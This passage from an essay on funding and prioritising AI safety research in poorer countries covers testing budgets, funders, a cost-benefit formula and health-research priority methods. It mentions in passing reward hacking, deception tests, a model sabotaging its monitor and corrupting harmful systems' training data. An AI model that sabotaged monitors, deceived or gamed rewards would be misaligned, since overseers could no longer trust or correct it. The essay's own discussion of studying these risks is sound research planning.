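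These rates give a rough budget for testing one new language:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from five models | 15,750 responses of 300 tokens | $47 |
| AI judge | 800 tokens read per response | $25 |
| Translation | 315 requests at $0.50 | $158 |
| Human checks | 500 responses, three judgements each at $0.20 | $300 |
| One researcher for six months | 1,000 hours at $8.75 to $18 | $8,750 to $18,000 |
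| **Total** | | **about $9,300 to $18,500** |

The researcher's pay is the least reliable figure, because it is based on the rates for translators and students. An experienced scientist would cost more. Even at these lower rates, fees to AI companies make up less than 1% of the total. Having three people judge all 15,750 responses would cost $9,450, about 200 times the fees for generating them.

Writing new questions also costs more than translating old ones. If a nurse in Kano was paid $18 an hour and took ten minutes to write and check each question, 315 questions would cost $945. That is six times the price of the translations, but still a small part of the budget.

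A large benchmark needs many such people. Azime and colleagues used 30 annotators, 10 coordinators and 5 other staff for ten languages. Labour-intensive research is easier for poorer countries to afford because wages there are usually lower, while a token costs the same in Nairobi as in London.

### Field data

Research outside the laboratory adds costs for travel, food and rent. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which collected speech in Kenyan languages, paid speakers $16 for each validated hour of recordings. Transcribers earned $38 an hour and reviewers earned $27. If those two rates are also per hour of recorded speech, then recording, transcribing and reviewing 100 hours would cost about $8,100. The project also paid for its field staff's accommodation, at roughly $23 to $38 a night, as well as venues, meals, phone credit and refreshments for the speakers.

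Measuring AI's effects on informal workers would cost much more. The experiment with grain traders in Kumasi needed about 6,900 people to detect a 10% rise in profits. If one phone interview cost only $2, calling everyone weekly for three months would cost about $180,000. Interviewing them four times instead would cost about $55,000, before paying researchers or making the list of traders.

Some funders pay for work on this scale. Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation* describes a £2.75 million programme of experiments to test which AI tools work in practice in Africa and Asia. The UK government contributed £1 million, as part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

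### When a team needs its own hardware

A team that only asks models questions has little reason to buy computers. For $9,000, it could buy 900 million output tokens, enough to run the one-language test about 190 times. It needs hardware, owned or rented, to retrain a model or examine its internals, as Oppong and colleagues did.

Ireri and colleagues estimate that a computer able to run a mid-size model, with about 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), costs $4,500 to $9,000. The largest downloadable models need a cluster that costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand. Training a model usually takes more memory than running it. Azime and colleagues used data-centre chips to train their African safety filters, even though the filters were small.

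Researchers can still do useful work on a cheaper machine. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. With such a card, a team could study how a model learns to refuse requests, but could not study the newest models. No poor country can match what the companies that build those models spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

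### Will falling prices solve the problem?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

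Falling model prices help with jobs that any sufficiently good model can do, such as judging responses or drafting translations. If a model judges Hausa responses well enough today, a team can probably buy equally good judgements for much less next year.

Falling prices help less with the models under test, because safety researchers usually want to test whatever people are using now. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5 to 10-fold a year. But the cost of running the newest models rose 3 to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or went up.

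If the newest models followed that trend, the responses for the one-language test would cost between $140 and $850 a year later instead of $47. These estimates may be too high, since Gundlach and colleagues studied difficult science, maths and programming problems, and a model needs less reasoning to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Even $850 would be less than a tenth of the test's budget. But most university groups couldn't afford a $50,000 test of agents if its cost rose by the same proportion.

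Wages are unlikely to fall nearly this fast, so they will probably make up a growing share of the cost of simple tests. A funder that offers only computing credits would then be covering the cost that researchers need the least help with.

### Cheaper methods and what they depend on

Ireri and colleagues suggest several ways to save money. The easiest is to use free software, such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute built for running evaluations. A team that downloads it can keep its copy even if the institute stops supporting it. But the software doesn't include questions in local languages, and its ready-made test environments may be designed around a stable connection and plenty of data, which a team would have to change itself.

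They also suggest using a small model to sort the responses and sending only the difficult ones to an expensive judge. This can badly understate the failure rate in a language that the small model handles poorly. Suppose 5% of the 15,750 responses are unsafe and the small model sends only 60% of those to the judge. The team would then report a failure rate of 3%, and would have saved at most $25. Sorting may be worthwhile for an agent test that costs thousands of dollars, but someone should check a random sample of the responses that the small model did not send to the judge.

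Another method, quantisation, stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but only about 35 at 4 bits. The quantised version may not behave exactly like the original, so a team should compare the two on a small set of requests before drawing conclusions about the model the public uses.

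Universities can also share a cluster. This spreads the cost, but they have to agree on who uses it first, and one breakdown can stop everyone's work.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and other companies offer credits or grants for computing. These can pay for experiments that a university could not afford, but a company may be slow to renew its support for a team that embarrasses it. Credits also tend to tie researchers to one company's products. A team running a $47 test would do better to pay for it themselves and stay independent.

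Researchers who pay for AI models also depend on the companies that provide them. While Akinode and colleagues were working on their benchmark, the provider withdrew Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the team could report only the results it already had from those models. Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 to write their scenarios, partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked sensitive topics. If Grok had been stricter, they would have had to write more by hand. Saving every response and writing some of the material without AI reduce these risks.

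### Where the money comes from

In Latin America, the main funder of groups that work on catastrophic AI risk has been Open Philanthropy, an American organisation now called Coefficient Giving. One informal estimate put its spending on these groups at roughly $800,000, but three grants total more than that. Open Philanthropy recommended $301,197 in June 2023 for Condor Camp, a residential programme for Brazilian students. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024) records a further $652,465, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records $77,000 for the six-month scholarships in Buenos Aires.

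These total $1,030,662, and about 93% of it went to Condor Camp, which has since closed. Relying on one or two donors is also risky for everyone else. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, its owners' charitable funding disappeared too, and related groups in the region had to cancel outreach.

National science councils could be a steadier source of funding. Brazil's CNPq, Argentina's CONICET and Chile's ANID all fund AI research, but none seems to have a programme for AI safety. A linguist or computer scientist could propose a test costing $10,000 to $20,000 as an ordinary project, so a dedicated programme should not be necessary.

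In Africa, much of the money is foreign aid. IDRC, a Canadian public agency that funds research in developing countries, and Britain's foreign ministry jointly fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. They also fund both flagship projects of the Hub's partner, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* lists a four-year budget of 1,977,900 Canadian dollars for another African project, or about 494,000 a year.

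Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its AI safety institute, about twenty times as much per year as it set aside for LEPSAI. Britain started the taskforce that became its institute with £100 million. These bodies do different work, but the funding gap makes it unrealistic to expect an African laboratory to offer everything a British or Canadian institute does.

### Do funders decide what people study?

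Funders state different aims. Open Philanthropy supported Condor Camp to help students discuss existential risk, and listed the grant under its work to build a community focused on global catastrophes. It also recommended $653,072 for a group called Tlön to translate and distribute writing on AI safety and catastrophic risk. The Argentine scholarships came from a call for work on risks from transformative AI, and researchers in Buenos Aires mostly study shared problems.

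IDRC wants the African Hub to represent African priorities and to strengthen democracy, peace and inclusive development. One of the Hub's main current projects studies how AI harms women and girls, with help from community organisations.

Funders could have produced this pattern by steering researchers, or by choosing people who already shared their interests. AI4D, an aid programme, lists 1,247,800 Canadian dollars for a project at Research ICT Africa, Orembo's think tank, whose plan included a "legal and rights-based analysis" of AI governance. The money may have encouraged criticism like Orembo's, or Research ICT Africa may have won it because its staff already held similar views.

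Aid agencies do not always keep researchers away from frontier risk. For example, British and Canadian aid supported Jonathan Shock's work on Ireri and colleagues' paper about severe risks.

Companies have more obvious interests. The Global Center on AI Governance worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and on a white paper about cloud policy. Google sells cloud services, and the authorities oversee how companies handle personal data. Another funder might have chosen a different subject, though the partnership doesn't prove that Google influenced the advice.

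The best evidence that funders steer research still comes from Ghana's health research programme, whose local priorities differed from those of foreign funders. Researchers could look for the same effect in AI safety by comparing what a group published in the two years before a large grant with what it published in the two years after. A funder could also run two calls for proposals, one naming a topic and one leaving it open, and publish the subjects that applicants chose in each. If most applicants to the open call proposed work on loan refusals and almost none mentioned deceptive models, or the reverse, the funder would know how much its usual calls were shaping what people proposed.

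## How should a small budget be divided among topics?

The best division depends mainly on how much the funder values benefits abroad and how likely other researchers are to do the same work anyway. It also depends on how much the results would help people at home, whether they would change anyone's decision, and what the research would cost.

### Comparing two projects

One way to combine these criteria is:

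value per dollar = (1 − d) × a × (L + gW) / C

This formula is an illustration, not an established method. The example uses invented numbers to compare testing a medical chatbot in a local language with a project on a shared alignment problem, such as reward hacking.

| Letter | Meaning | Local test | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that others will produce the result in time | 0.1 | 0.8 |
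| a | Chance that the result changes a decision | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| L | Benefit at home if it does | 10 | 2 |
| W | Benefit abroad if it does | 1 | 1,000 |
| g | Weight the funder gives to benefits abroad | Same for both | Same for both |
| C | Cost | Same for both | Same for both |

L and W need a common unit, such as the number of serious injuries prevented. If g is 0, the funder cares only about people at home. If g is 1, an injury abroad matters as much as one at home. Because the two projects cost the same, C doesn't affect the comparison, and their values are:

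local test: 0.9 × 0.3 × (10 + g) = 2.7 + 0.27g

shared project: 0.2 × 0.02 × (2 + 1,000g) = 0.008 + 4g

| g | Local test | Shared project, d = 0.8 | Shared project, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2.97 | 4.01 | 1.00 |

The local test is the better choice when g is below about 0.72. A health minister who answers only to voters at home should therefore choose it, while a foundation that values everyone equally should choose the shared project. Their choices could differ even if they agreed about all the dangers and probabilities.

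Two foundations that both set g at 1 could still disagree about d, the chance that a large laboratory will solve the alignment problem in time anyway. The shared project is the better choice only if d is below about 0.85, so a foundation that puts it at 0.95 should choose the local test. Nobody can estimate d precisely enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9, so reasonable people will often disagree. The estimate of a is just as uncertain. If the shared project had a 1% chance of changing a decision instead of 2%, the local test would be the better choice even at g = 1.

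The numbers for the local test are easier to check. A team can ask the official who buys software for the clinics what result would stop the purchase, and ask AI companies whether they plan to run the same test. If the companies that promised in New Delhi to test more languages were likely to cover this one, d for the local test might rise from 0.1 to 0.8. The shared project would then be the better choice at any g above about 0.15.

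Wiaterek and Perlo advise against replication, which in effect means avoiding projects with a high d. This is sensible, but it doesn't always favour local topics, because d can be low for a shared problem that few people study and high for a local problem that three companies are already working on.

### How health researchers rank topics

Health researchers have used a more formal method since 2006. It takes its name from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which developed it with money from the World Bank. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, describes how it works:

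1. Organisers and funders decide which health problem, population and place the research should help, and how soon.
2. They choose criteria. The standard ones are whether researchers can answer the question, whether the answer would lead to something effective, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reduce inequality.
3. Dozens of experts propose questions, and the organisers merge the duplicates.
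4. Each expert scores every question on every criterion, giving 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for undecided. Experts who don't know enough leave the space blank.
5. The organisers average the scores for each criterion and then average across the criteria, which gives each question a score from 0 to 100. They can give some criteria more weight if patients, officials or funders think those matter more.

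*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* (Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to pneumonia, which was then killing about 1.6 million young children a year. Forty-five researchers proposed more than 500 ideas, which the organisers reduced to 158 questions. The top-ranked question was what prevents families in developing countries from seeking and getting care for a child with pneumonia. It scored between 88 and 93 on four criteria but only 57 on its potential to reduce deaths. The simple average of these scores was 83.8, so the lower final score of 79.7 implies that the people who set the weights cared more about deaths than about the other criteria.

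Nine of the 158 questions concerned oxygen treatment, and they ranked anywhere from 11th to 144th. A funder who made "oxygen" a priority could easily have paid for a study of one of the low-ranked questions. "Multilingual safety" is probably too broad in the same way. It covers both testing safeguards on mixed Hindi and English, where they often fail, and producing another translation of an old list of requests.

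A more recent exercise dealt with wasting, a form of malnutrition that makes children dangerously thin. In *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema* (Daniel, Bendabenda and colleagues, 2026), 50 people from 23 countries scored 150 questions. The top question, with 93.9 points, was how well treatment works if health workers gradually reduce the amount of therapeutic food. Thirteen of the top 20 questions were about delivering care, and none was about discovering new treatments.

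Daniel and colleagues left out the cost of the research because it varies so much between countries. That makes sense for a global list, but a national funder has to include it. According to *Health research priority setting in Zambia*, local researchers and health workers used the method in 2011 to choose ten priorities for the health of mothers and children. Their criteria included cost, feasibility and the chance of informing policy, which are close to C and a in the formula.

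### What the method gets wrong

CHNRI rankings reflect the views of their scorers, who are mostly researchers. In the wasting exercise, 78% of the scorers called themselves researchers, and no patients or caregivers took part. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) found in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* that 37 of the first 50 exercises involved no outside stakeholders. *Research Priorities on the Relationship between Wasting and Stunting* relied on 18 scorers, and most of those who responded were academics at Western institutions. *Research Priorities to Improve the Management of Acute Malnutrition in Infants* included too few governments and front-line workers from developing countries, perhaps because it used an online survey.

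Igor Rudan, who led the development of the method, reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. This means only that adding more scorers of the same kind would not change the result. A group of nurses could still reject a ranking that a group of professors agreed on.

The method can also confirm an institution's existing priorities. The WHO staff behind the pneumonia exercise were happy to find that its priorities largely matched the research they already supported. The match may mean that they had chosen well, or that they had consulted people who thought as they did.

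Short time horizons lower the ranking of long-term research. The pneumonia exercise used a horizon of five to ten years for benefits, and 20 of its 30 lowest-ranked questions proposed entirely new treatments or other interventions. *Research priorities to address the global burden of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* acknowledges that its criteria and ten-year horizon disadvantaged basic science. An AI safety exercise with a two-year horizon would probably rank a theory of goal misgeneralisation near the bottom, whatever its eventual value.

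Even a good ranking may have little effect. *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* describes an Australian team's review of 91 priority-setting studies in low- and middle-income countries. Many had no plan for turning their priorities into research projects. In 2009, WHO showed its child health priorities to funders, and sixteen said how they would divide an imaginary $100 among the ten priorities for each disease. Their preferences often differed from the researchers'.

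Averaging can also give a high score to a question that fails on effectiveness. A question that scored 100 on four criteria and 0 on effectiveness would average 80, less than four points below the winning pneumonia question's simple average of 83.8. The formula instead gives zero value to a project with no chance of changing a decision. The standard CHNRI criteria also leave out the chance that someone else will do the work. Only two of the first 50 exercises had a criterion about filling a key gap or making a breakthrough, and 11 had one about low cost. Anyone who adapts the method to AI safety should add both criteria.

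### Who chose the AI agendas?

Researchers have drawn up several agendas for AI, but most list topics without ranking them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in April 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates it. AI4GS's *AI for the Global South* sets out 12 research questions from a meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) produced a ranking in *Expert Survey* by asking specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research.

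| Agenda | Who took part | How they chose topics |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More than 100 people from 11 countries | Eight experts wrote a draft from existing agendas, and participants commented |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | More than 100 people from 13 countries | Organisers updated the first edition, and participants commented |
| AI4GS | More than 40 experts | Groups proposed questions, and participants voted |
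| Expert survey | 53 of 515 invited researchers | Respondents rated importance and tractability |

The eight experts who led the first Singapore Consensus worked in North America, China and Singapore. Their sources included the agendas of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's safety institute. The contributors include one person from a Latin American institution, Inria Chile, and nobody from an African one. Such a process will tend to favour questions that large laboratories already study. Those questions may well be important, but they are also where a small team is most likely to duplicate other people's work.

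The second edition had a somewhat wider range of contributors, including Urvashi Aneja, who helped found the Global South network, and Stephanie Kasaon, a co-author of the African framework for severe risks. It gives more prominence to societal resilience, meaning how well a society can prepare for and respond to AI failures and misuse. It also describes developing safety benchmarks in many languages as a persistent challenge, so a safety test in Yoruba could be local research and still contribute to a shared agenda.

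AI4GS started with a different group of people and reached different priorities. Its list of questions includes how to help informal workers, how to make AI usable across dialects and in speech, and how communities can control their data. Wiaterek and Perlo's three examples of local research all fit under questions on the list. Only the last question on the list deals directly with AI that escapes its owners' control. There, AI4GS proposes studying ways to disrupt harmful systems, such as corrupting their training data.

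But a meeting about the Global South can also have a narrow group of participants. Of the 44 contributors AI4GS lists, 14 worked at the Abu Dhabi university that hosted the meeting, three at African universities and two at Latin American ones. Four worked at the Indian research laboratory of Microsoft, which sponsored the meeting. Few of the participants worked in the regions with the least money for research. Many people who work in rich countries come from poorer ones, though, so these numbers don't show whose experience shaped the list.

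O'Brien and colleagues scored each topic by multiplying its average importance by its average tractability, both rated from 1 to 5. Predicting which new abilities models will gain as they grow ranked first, with 21.25 points out of 25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers ranked second, and tests for deception and related abilities ranked third.

This ranking is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 2, the topic would have fallen to joint eighth. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the survey gives only a rough indication of priorities.

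The survey also provides almost no information about local topics. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas, including cultural sensitivity and fairness across languages and cultures, out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. The demographic questions covered respondents' jobs and expertise but not their countries.

The definitions would have put many local topics at a disadvantage anyway. A topic counted as important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, and $10 billion is about 12 times the annual output of São Tomé and Príncipe. A topic counted as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, which is little help to a group deciding how to spend $20,000.

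A research council could run its own CHNRI exercise fairly cheaply. It should invite nurses, market traders and software buyers as well as computer scientists, and let people score by phone or in person. It could also run the scoring twice, once with researchers and once with everyone else. Before spending any money, it should then discuss the questions on which the two groups disagreed.

### Results that arrive too late

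An accurate study is of little use if the system it tested is no longer available. AI4GS warns that models often change substantially before the results of a randomized trial come out. By the time results came out from the trial of AI Consult in Nairobi, newer models had surpassed the one it tested.

In the formula, delay reduces a. Suppose the chance that a result still applies halves every year. If the local test took 18 months, a would fall from 0.3 to about 0.106, and the shared project would be the better choice at any g above about 0.24 instead of 0.72. This assumes that the alignment result doesn't become outdated, which may be generous.

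AI4GS says that when a proper study is too slow, people often skip it or rely on benchmark scores and the number of daily users. Neither shows whether patients recovered. AI4GS suggests cheaper ways to collect data, surveys that adapt as they go, and audits that need only part of a company's data. It also suggests using AI to simulate possible outcomes. That could help a team choose what to test, but a simulation built from existing data may leave out the same people who are missing from the data.

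A funder can also match the length of a study to how quickly its subject changes. The next update may change whether a chatbot gives the right dose in Hausa, so a test of this should take only a few weeks. Whether busy clinicians follow an alert depends on their training, their workload and when the alert appears. Those conditions change more slowly, so a long trial is easier to justify.

### Why not fund only the best project?

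Splitting a small budget among topics can be better than spending it all on the top-ranked one, because the second project on a topic usually adds less than the first. Suppose g is 0.5, so the local test is worth 2.8 and the shared project 2.0, and each further project of the same kind is worth half as much as the one before. Three local tests would be worth about 5.0, while two local tests and one shared project would be worth about 6.3.

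Skills also carry over from one project to another. Someone who has built a Hausa-language medical test for AI models has learned how to write clear scoring rules, check an AI judge and repeat a question often enough to trust the answer. She could use the same skills to test whether a model sabotages its monitor. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats projects separately.

AI4GS warns, however, that adapting existing systems can bring such easy gains that it crowds out long-term work on foundations, such as new model designs that need less hardware. A funder who wants some of that work should set money aside for it and compare long-term projects with one another rather than with short-term tests.

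With $100,000, a funder that gave moderate weight to benefits abroad could spend about $60,000 on about four local tests, each with an official or clinic that has agreed to use the result. It could spend $20,000 on a shared problem, preferably one where local conditions add something to the research, and keep $20,000 for training people and repeating the tests when models change. These shares are a judgement, not a result of the formula. A foundation that valued everyone equally and knew of a neglected shared problem could reasonably spend most of its money on that problem.

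### When AI does more of the research

AI systems do a growing share of safety research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that developers use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work. Rudan says AI models can now take part in every step of a CHNRI exercise, including proposing and scoring the questions.

If technical labour becomes cheap, access to data and people's trust will limit research more. An AI agent may be able to write testing software in an hour, but it can't give itself permission to read a clinic's records or persuade traders in Kumasi to reveal their profits. Teams with local data and trust would have an advantage that large laboratories couldn't easily copy. Projects that need only a public model and a list of translated prompts would be the easiest for others to automate, so their d would rise.

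The same tools would also help small teams with shared problems. If AI cut the cost of the shared project to a quarter, the project would beat the local test at any g above about 0.17. But if AI also helped large laboratories enough to raise d from 0.8 to 0.95, that threshold would return to 0.72. Access matters here too, because a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model may speed up more than a team using the public one.

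Local data may also become easier to get. A voice agent that spoke good Hausa could interview thousands of people for little more than the cost of the calls, and better translation would let foreign laboratories do more of the work. Akinode and colleagues found that AI judges still agree with people less often in languages with little data. That gap could close, so a funder that spent its whole budget on the assumption that local data would stay scarce might regret it.

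The technical work of checking oversight systems made of AI could also become scarcer. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, people may struggle to understand and verify these systems. Someone will have to check whether they work, preferably someone who doesn't depend on the company that built them. This is a shared problem, and researchers in Nairobi or Buenos Aires could help with it if companies gave them access.

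To find out which of these effects is larger, funders could ask each team to record how many weeks it spent writing software, waiting for access to a model, getting permission to collect data, and finding people to check the answers. If the software took two days and the clinic's permission took five months, the next grant should probably pay for someone to work with clinics rather than another programmer.
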